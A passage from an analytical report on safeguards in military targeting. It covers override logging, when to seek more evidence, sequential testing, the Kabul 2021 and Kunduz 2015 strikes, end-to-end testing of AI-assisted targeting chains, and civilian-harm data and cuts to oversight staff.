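Sometimes a person should overrule a veto, because checks raise false alarms. The reason should be new information about whatever failed the check. A photograph taken this morning can justify lifting a veto on old data, and a test against a known aircraft can justify lifting one on the identification equipment. A high score, a senior rank or a deadline is not a sufficient reason. Before the strike on Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings about old data for "expediency", which isn't evidence about the building.

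Each override should cover one target. Overriding the check for a whole list amounts to switching it off, and anyone who orders that should have to acknowledge doing so.

Chandrasekaran describes a record that would let reviewers reconstruct a decision. It includes the case identifier, the model version, the probabilities the model gave, the threshold in force and the final outcome. For an override, the record should also state which veto applied, who lifted it, when, and on what new evidence. Changes to thresholds should go in the same log. Otherwise staff could avoid recording overrides by, for example, raising the limit on the age of data from one year to ten.

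Recording names helps with accountability as well as learning. American military law punishes dereliction of duty even if nobody intended to hit a civilian building, but according to Just Security, a prosecution would have to tie the failure to a particular person. A log could provide that link, and it could also clear an officer who lifted a veto for a good reason and turned out to be wrong.

If staff override nearly every veto of one kind, the log alone isn't enough to tell whether the check is too sensitive or the staff are too hurried. Someone outside the unit would have to re-examine a random sample of the overridden cases against fresh evidence.

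An air-defence crew has no time to write down its reasons before it fires, but it can explain the decision afterwards. Automatic recorders can preserve what the screens showed if commanders leave them on, which American commanders in the Gulf War did not do.

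## When should it ask for more evidence, and which evidence?

Evidence is worth gathering only if some possible answer would change the decision. The value of information is the amount that an answer is expected to save, worked out before anyone knows what the answer will be:

value = (expected cost of the best choice now) − (average expected cost of the best choice after the answer)

A request is worthwhile if this value exceeds its cost in time, equipment and risk.

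### Evidence that could change the decision

The vehicle that both the drone and the satellite flagged has a 76.6% chance of being a launcher. If a wrongful strike counts as much as 100 missed targets, a recommendation requires that chance to be 99.0%. Suppose the staff can request further looks from independent sensors with the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate.

| Further answers | Chance of a launcher | Cheaper choice |
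| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.6% | Dismiss |
| One positive | 98.3% | Dismiss |
| One negative | 25.6% | Dismiss |
| Two positives | 99.9% | Recommend |

If the staff can get only one more answer, it has no value, because they would dismiss the vehicle either way. With two answers, they can recommend the vehicle if both are positive and otherwise dismiss it. Two positives occur for 81% of launchers but only 0.25% of other vehicles, so this rule has an expected loss of 0.20 missed targets, against 0.77 for dismissing now, an improvement of about 0.56. Software that judged each request separately would never request the first look, so the software has to plan at least two steps ahead.

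One better source could replace the pair. A single answer can raise the chance that the vehicle is a launcher above 99.0% only if its likelihood ratio is at least 31. Suppose a close photograph from the side shows a launching tube on 95% of launchers and appears to show one on 1% of other vehicles. A positive answer would then have a ratio of 95 and raise the chance to 99.7%.

### When to stop looking

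The staff do not have to order every look in advance. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a sequential test that decides after each observation whether to continue. It multiplies the likelihood ratios so far and compares the product with two bounds:

upper bound ≈ (1 − β) / α

lower bound ≈ β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of mistaking an ordinary vehicle for a launcher, and β is the acceptable chance of dismissing a real launcher. The test accepts "launcher" at the upper bound, rejects it at the lower bound and requires another observation in between. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations of the same kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

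The bounds do not include the base rate, so a routine choice of α can be disastrous. With an α of 5% and a β of 10%, the upper bound is 18. A single alert from the drone reaches it, yet only 15.4% of such alerts in the province are right. To raise the odds from 1:99 to the 100:1 required for a recommendation, the product has to reach 9,900, so α must be about one in 11,000. Three positive answers give 5,832, so the test continues, and a fourth takes the product over the bound.

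With the same β, the lower bound is about 0.1. The vehicle with two alerts is at 324, so dismissing it would take four negative answers in a row. Staff who are short of drones can raise the lower bound to dismiss vehicles sooner, but they will miss more launchers.

The test works only if each observation adds independent evidence and the staff count negative results as well as positive ones. If they count only the positives, an ordinary vehicle with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each observation will produce four false alarms after an average of 80 observations.

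### Waiting before an irreversible act

The 99.0% threshold comes from comparing striking with dismissing, but the staff can also strike later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own when an act is irreversible and better information may arrive.

Suppose a depot has a 99.5% chance of being a lawful target, which is above the threshold for a strike. Striking now has an expected loss equivalent to 0.5 missed targets. If the staff first ask for one more look from a sensor of the same quality, and drop the depot if the result is negative, the expected loss falls to about 0.12. The extra look is therefore worth about 0.38 missed targets, even though the depot was already above the threshold.

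Waiting also has drawbacks, because the target may move or fire and the rest of the evidence gets older. In the depot example, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of losing the target in the meantime is below 43%. A fixed depot should easily meet that condition, but a mobile launcher may not.

A drone sent to take a second look can't be used elsewhere at the same time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, acknowledges that demand for intelligence collection has generally outpaced supply. People are scarce too. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs. Staff therefore have to rank requests by how much each could save per hour of sensor or analyst time.

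An air-defence crew can keep asking for more evidence until the last moment an interceptor would still work. If a missile is 100 seconds away and the crew must fire with at least 40 seconds left, they have up to 60 seconds to repeat an identification query or call another ship's controllers. But waiting that long may leave them no time for a second shot if the first misses.

### What to ask for

Asking people to "confirm the target" encourages them to look for things that fit the label. It is more useful to ask about a specific doubt, such as whether a former naval building has changed use since 2013, and to look for evidence that would disprove the identification. A playground would be useful evidence because it is very unlikely at a base, whereas vans are about as likely at a school as at a base. The staff should also write down beforehand which answer would stop the strike, so that nobody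 can explain it away afterwards.

The source should not share the first one's errors, since a repeated mistake looks like confirmation. Four common requests differ in what they can settle:

| Request | Doubt it can settle | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer image | Whether the site has visibly changed | A new use behind an unchanged exterior |
| Another kind of sensor | Whether the object only looks like a launcher | Who owns it, or a position error copied from the first sensor |
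| Civilian maps and records | Whether a building is a school, clinic or office | Unlisted places, and almost anything about vehicles |
| Fresh analyst | Whether the first analyst misread the evidence | Anything that is not in the file |

For an old entry on a fixed building, it is usually best to check public records first, because this takes little effort and doesn't depend on the imagery. In an invented example, a building has a 5% chance of being a school, 80% of schools appear in public listings, and listings wrongly show 0.5% of military buildings as schools. Finding a school listing raises the chance to 89%. Finding none lowers it only to about 1%, because 20% of schools are unlisted. Albergotti writes that an internet search alone could have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. An enemy could list a depot as a school, so a match should lead to a closer look rather than be treated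 as proof.

When it is unclear whether something has moved, a newer image is the better choice. When a vehicle resembles a launcher, a different kind of sensor is likely to be more useful than another overhead photograph. Having a new analyst review the existing image requires no aircraft, but the analyst should study the image before seeing the label.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans at the airport, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

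General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the American forces in the region, described the day at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of them conflicted, but they repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and two men collected a bag. Drones followed the car for about eight hours. Men unloaded bags and jugs from it, and later loaded it with items that the team took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it entered a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit the car.

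Each observation fitted both a bomb plot and an ordinary working day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the bag stood out because the airport attack had involved a computer bag. Such details can mislead a team that overrates them. Suppose the car had a 10% chance of carrying a bomb at the start, and the team then saw ten things that were each 1.1 times as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker. The chance would rise to 22%. If the team treated each one as twice as likely for a bomber, it would calculate 99.1%.

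McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike", but also that the team lacked time to study the pattern of life around the target. Both statements can be true. The team spent hours tracking where the car went but did not find out who was driving it. At 9:35 a.m. the car had stopped at a compound that McKenzie later learned included the office of an aid group, Nutrition and Education International. The team then had more than seven hours before the strike to find out who worked there. Knowing this would have given them an innocent explanation for the bags and jugs, though it would not have cleared the car.

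Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He concluded that the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was linking it to that house and car. He blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. He recommended adding a "red team" to argue against the identification, the Associated Press reports. He also found that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike. The support teams could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, CBS News reports.

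The false belief persisted after the strike. The team reported a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had held a bomb, but later analysis found that a propane tank was the most likely cause. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023), the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day, but the Pentagon did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

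Said limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls his findings remarkably narrow and argues that the strike raises questions about the drone programme's basic methods. Just Security has the stronger argument on confirmation bias, because the error came from treating weak evidence as strong, and watching for longer can make that worse.

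### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

The crew who attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, asked for more evidence several times. United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs their conversations from the aircraft's recordings.

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship was supporting Afghan troops who planned to clear a government compound that the Americans believed the Taliban held. The aircraft had moved to avoid a threat from the ground and was circling too far out to locate targets precisely. The coordinates pointed its camera at an empty field, and the crew instead chose a large compound about 300 metres away, which was a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

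The navigator asked the American controller on the ground whether this was the objective, and fifteen seconds later the controller said it was. But neither the controller nor his commander could see the compound. They were relying on descriptions from Afghan partners and did not tell the crew this.

The aircraft then moved overhead, where its sensors were more accurate. The camera operator re-entered the coordinates and found a different compound, which was the real objective. He asked for confirmation before the crew declared anyone hostile. The navigator told the controller only about the older, less accurate reading, in which the coordinates had led to an open field. The crew never told anyone outside the aircraft about the new reading, which was the strongest evidence of a mistake.

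Next, the crew asked for a description. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which the investigators note would match a typical Afghan urban area. The crew then asked which side the gate was on. This question could distinguish the two compounds. The answer, "north", fitted the hospital and not the real objective, and the crew treated it as decisive. Later they asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building, which gave him the answer they expected.

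The ground commander approved the strike partly because he thought enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the objective. The convoy was still about nine kilometres away and was not under fire. Asking the convoy for its position would have tested that belief.

The crew's most useful request would have been for a headquarters to identify the compound on their screen from its coordinates. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list since October 2014. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early without the relevant charts, and a communications failure blocked an email with the hospital's location, but they could still use voice radio. They radioed the target's coordinates less than a minute before firing, and the headquarters did not acknowledge the message. During the attack, staff there matched the coordinates to the hospital on their own display.

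The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, then fired on it for half an hour and killed at least 30 people. MSF later counted 42 dead, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which attributes the strike to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures. The equipment failures explain why the crew lacked the no-strike list, but not why the navigator passed on the older reading.

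### Vetting and validation

American doctrine already includes formal requests for evidence. In target vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Validation checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and is lawful to attack. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* lists the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the vetting agencies. Before vetting begins, a target's electronic folder needs at least basic entries on collateral damage and on the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose.

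Vetting is nonetheless optional, according to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Commanders decide whether to strike, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Urgent targets can still be vetted, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) defines a time frame for expedited vetting. The instruction also warns in bold type that failures of due diligence can have strategic repercussions, as Aftergood (2016) reports in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

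*JP 3-60* also says that intelligence agencies "should" get another chance to raise concerns before a strike, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. Identification is a more fixed part of the process. A detection that remains unknown stays in the "find" step while sensors keep examining it, and combat identification must come before an engagement.

For planned targets, however, the manual says the later steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although they can lead to cancellation. That wording could encourage the kind of agreement that misled the crew at Kunduz. Repeated reviews of the Minab school left its military label in place.

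More reviews do not solve this if they all use the same target folder. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) found that Central Command followed joint doctrine before strikes, with several working groups and boards validating targets. But according to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so vetters would have to know to search them separately. For old entries on fixed sites, it would make sense to require vetting and at least one check against a source outside the target folder.

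### Software that identifies what is missing

The TBD label in Chandrasekaran's text classifier can trigger evidence collection, but it does not specify what evidence to collect.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether language models could identify why they were unable to answer a question. In their 650 cases, the right response was to search for documents if one was missing, ask the user for clarification if the question was ambiguous, or reason for longer if the problem was the model's own limited ability.

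The best of the six models identified the cause in 55% of cases, compared with 38% for always choosing "missing document". The models usually gave an ambiguous question as the cause. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly identified 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the software retrieves documents about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London. A targeting assistant with the same fault might ask an officer to clarify an order when it should request a new photograph.

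Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model write a follow-up question and then examining the possible answers. If the question has one factual answer, the model should search for it. If several answers would be reasonable, it should ask the user, and if the question just repeats the original, it should reason further. With a target file, the model should search for the answer to "What is this building used for now?" but ask the commander "Which of these two compounds do you mean?" Newer models may do much better than the ones in this test, but a military would still have to measure how often they request the right evidence on real target files.

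## How could anyone show that the checks work?

A targeting chain can fail even when every part has passed its own test, often because two parts interpret the same data differently. Suppose the target database sends the date each entry was last edited, but the veto on old data treats it as the date someone last confirmed the building's use. Both pass their tests because the database sends the correct edit dates and the veto blocks every date that is too old. But if an analyst corrected a spelling in an entry last week, the veto lets that entry through even if its judgement about the building is twelve years old.

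A test of the software alone also leaves out the people who use it. If a warning appears on 95% of out-of-date records but hurried users act on only one warning in five, the software and its users together stop just 19% of those records.

Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build other safety-critical systems, such as self-driving vehicles. The engineers set safety requirements for the whole system, then work out how each component could contribute to an accident and derive its requirements from that. This makes mismatches less likely, but engineers still have to test the whole chain to find the ones that remain.

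### Planting a fault

In an end-to-end test, which uses no live weapons, engineers plant a known fault early in the chain and record whether any stage stops it before someone approves a strike.

| Planted fault | Correct response |
| --- | --- |
| An old "military" label on a building that is now a clinic | The system withholds its recommendation and requests newer evidence |
| A friendly aircraft whose identification replies do not reach the ship | The screen shows that the channel has failed, and the crew asks another source |
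| One report that arrives again under a new number | The probability stays the same |
| Two lorries whose labels have swapped behind a barn | The display marks their identity as unresolved |

Staff should not know which cases contain faults, and most cases should be sound, because people who expect a fault look harder than usual. The sound cases also show how often the checks block a correct target.

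Suppose engineers plant 200 out-of-date records. The veto blocks 150, reviewers catch 20 of the remaining 50, and 30 end in an approved strike. The chain has missed 15% of the faults, and with a sample of this size the true miss rate is probably between 11% and 21%. If 3.5% of the records on a real target list were out of date, as in the earlier example of entries left unchecked for seven years, a 15% miss rate would mean that about 0.5% of strikes hit a building that had changed use.

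Red teams could run such tests. The Army reopened a red-team school in 2023 but later stopped funding its instructors, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

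(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 13 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran would be wrongful.

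Engineers can reduce the number of trials by planting faults. If 3.5% of records are out of date, the chain can miss up to 2.9% of them and still keep wrongful strikes from this cause below 0.1%. Catching about 105 planted faults without a miss would be enough to show this. But the result covers only the kind of fault the engineers planted, and they also need to know that the 3.5% figure is right.

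The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose 3,000 images show only 30 sites, and a system that misjudges one image of a site misjudges them all. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound is 10%. An error-free result is also weaker evidence if developers have corrected the system's mistakes on the same cases. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* cites federal guidance that agencies should evaluate AI on data the vendor cannot access, and reports that agencies have struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation.

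The bound applies only to the version of the system that was tested, in the conditions where it was tested. Suppose all 3,000 error-free trials were in desert, but a fifth of the targets in the next campaign are in snow, where the system is wrong 5% of the time. Its overall error rate is then at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish.

Retraining a model can correct some errors and introduce others. Engineers can easily rerun stored cases on each new version to see whether it has lost an ability. But if updates arrive as fast as they did in Maven's first field trial, they can't run 3,000 fresh trials for each one. It would be more practical to repeat the planted faults for every version and save the large trials for major changes and new theatres.

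### What to record

Tests can't include every situation, so staff also need records of real use. Besides scores and overrides, the log should include each case's inputs and their dates, the warnings, any abstention, and whatever anyone later learns about the target. Later findings are probably the hardest to collect, because they may come months later from a journalist or a relative, and someone has to match them to the right case.

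The records also have to include cases where no strike followed. Suppose a veto blocks 100 of 1,000 recommended targets, and forces strike the other 900, of which 2% turn out to be wrong. If 40 of the blocked targets were also wrong, the veto is good at finding errors. If only two were wrong, it does no better than blocking targets at random. The strike records would be identical in both cases, so someone has to investigate a random sample of the blocked targets.

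Near misses are useful for the same reason. The Gettysburg's crew almost fired on a third jet, and a record of what made someone yell "abort" could help other crews.

The Pentagon was building a platform for standardised reports of civilian harm, which could have stored later findings. The DoD Inspector General reports that it was due to enter use on 1 October 2025, but that the Army stopped funding it. The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm also told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. Without common terms, "probable" may mean different things in two logs. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work on this might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed this finding.

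### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Outside researchers can look at whether fewer civilians died after a military introduced AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, did this for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. These are the figures for the two years on either side, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike worked out from them:

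| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 31 of 153, but this is weak evidence of a real change because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

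Airwars records alleged strikes individually and gives a minimum number of civilian deaths. Its counts don't depend on the military's admissions, but they can miss deaths that nobody reported. They also include strikes that the United States may not have confirmed. If local reporting improved after 2017, the later figures would look worse even if the strikes were no more harmful.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

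Shabibi notes that the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules. He concludes that no evidence shows that AI reduced harm in Somalia. That is fair, but the looser rules could have caused the increase or hidden a benefit from AI. Maven may also have contributed to the increase by helping the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes.

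Repeating the analysis for today's much-changed software would be harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The figure of 104 strikes is the command's own count.

### Evidence that AI protects civilians

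The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has reported that an AI assistant reduced the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97% in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. The assistant helps staff analyse where civilians live and what they depend on, and several other units have asked for it. The centre also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. A defence official said the tool provided a "better layer of protection".

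Speed matters because an assessment must arrive before the strike to protect anyone. But the 97% figure does not show whether the faster assessments were accurate or whether they led commanders to change any plans. The figure also comes from the office that developed the assistant.

The farmer whom Maven detected before American forces did is a more direct example, because the forces then called off the strike. Casualty counts don't include such cases, so they could omit much of the good that AI does. At Barisha, however, Maven also detected something that people had missed, and the attack that followed may have killed two farm workers. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes includes no data.

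An exercise could test the claim by having some staffs plan strikes with the AI tools and others without them, in an area where the organisers had placed clinics and schools. If staffs found 80% of these sites without AI and 90% with it, about 200 sites in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers should also let staffs plan as many strikes as they like, because a tool that halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes would increase the number of errors.

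### Looking for errors after a strike

A low official count of errors may only mean that few people looked for them. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in the Iran campaign. That is a rate of 0.007%, but it measures investigations rather than errors. Cooper also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reports that Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in that war, though some may have been Israeli strikes.

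The 2025 campaign in Yemen allows a better comparison. In its annual report on civilian casualties, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for 153 deaths in three incidents, including 80 at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars says it had referred all three to the military (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. Its minimum for the port was 84, close to the official 80. The two sides differ mainly over the other incidents. The military may have found those claims unconvincing or may not have examined them thoroughly.

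Analysts may also have reason to fear reporting bad news. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's third-stage damage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job. Pentagon leaders held off ordering a third-stage assessment of the strike on the school in Minab, and one of Cohen's sources said they did so to avoid a repeat.

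### Fewer people to check

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes how the Pentagon cut the staff who work to prevent and investigate civilian harm. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers cuts at DOT&E, the office that oversees realistic tests of new weapons.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
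| All civilian-protection staff | just under 200 | about two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian-protection team | 16 | 1 |
| DOT&E's authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes DOT&E oversees | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The figures for the centre come from The Intercept, which puts Central Command's earlier team at 10.

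GAO found that the reorganisation of DOT&E streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that by August the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Outsiders had relied on such reports to learn, for example, that Aegis still had performance issues after the Gettysburg shootdown.

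The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Pentagon's civilian protection work had problems before the cuts. The inspector general found that slow hiring had delayed it, and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each task until December 2024. Even so, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025. Progress then stalled, and the Pentagon had fully met none of them when the plan's schedule ended that September.

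Central Command warned in early 2025 that cutting its team would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", and said the team needed at least nine people to function. The team had one person when the war with Iran began. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. According to Defense One, the commanders who had opposed the cuts supported the proposal.
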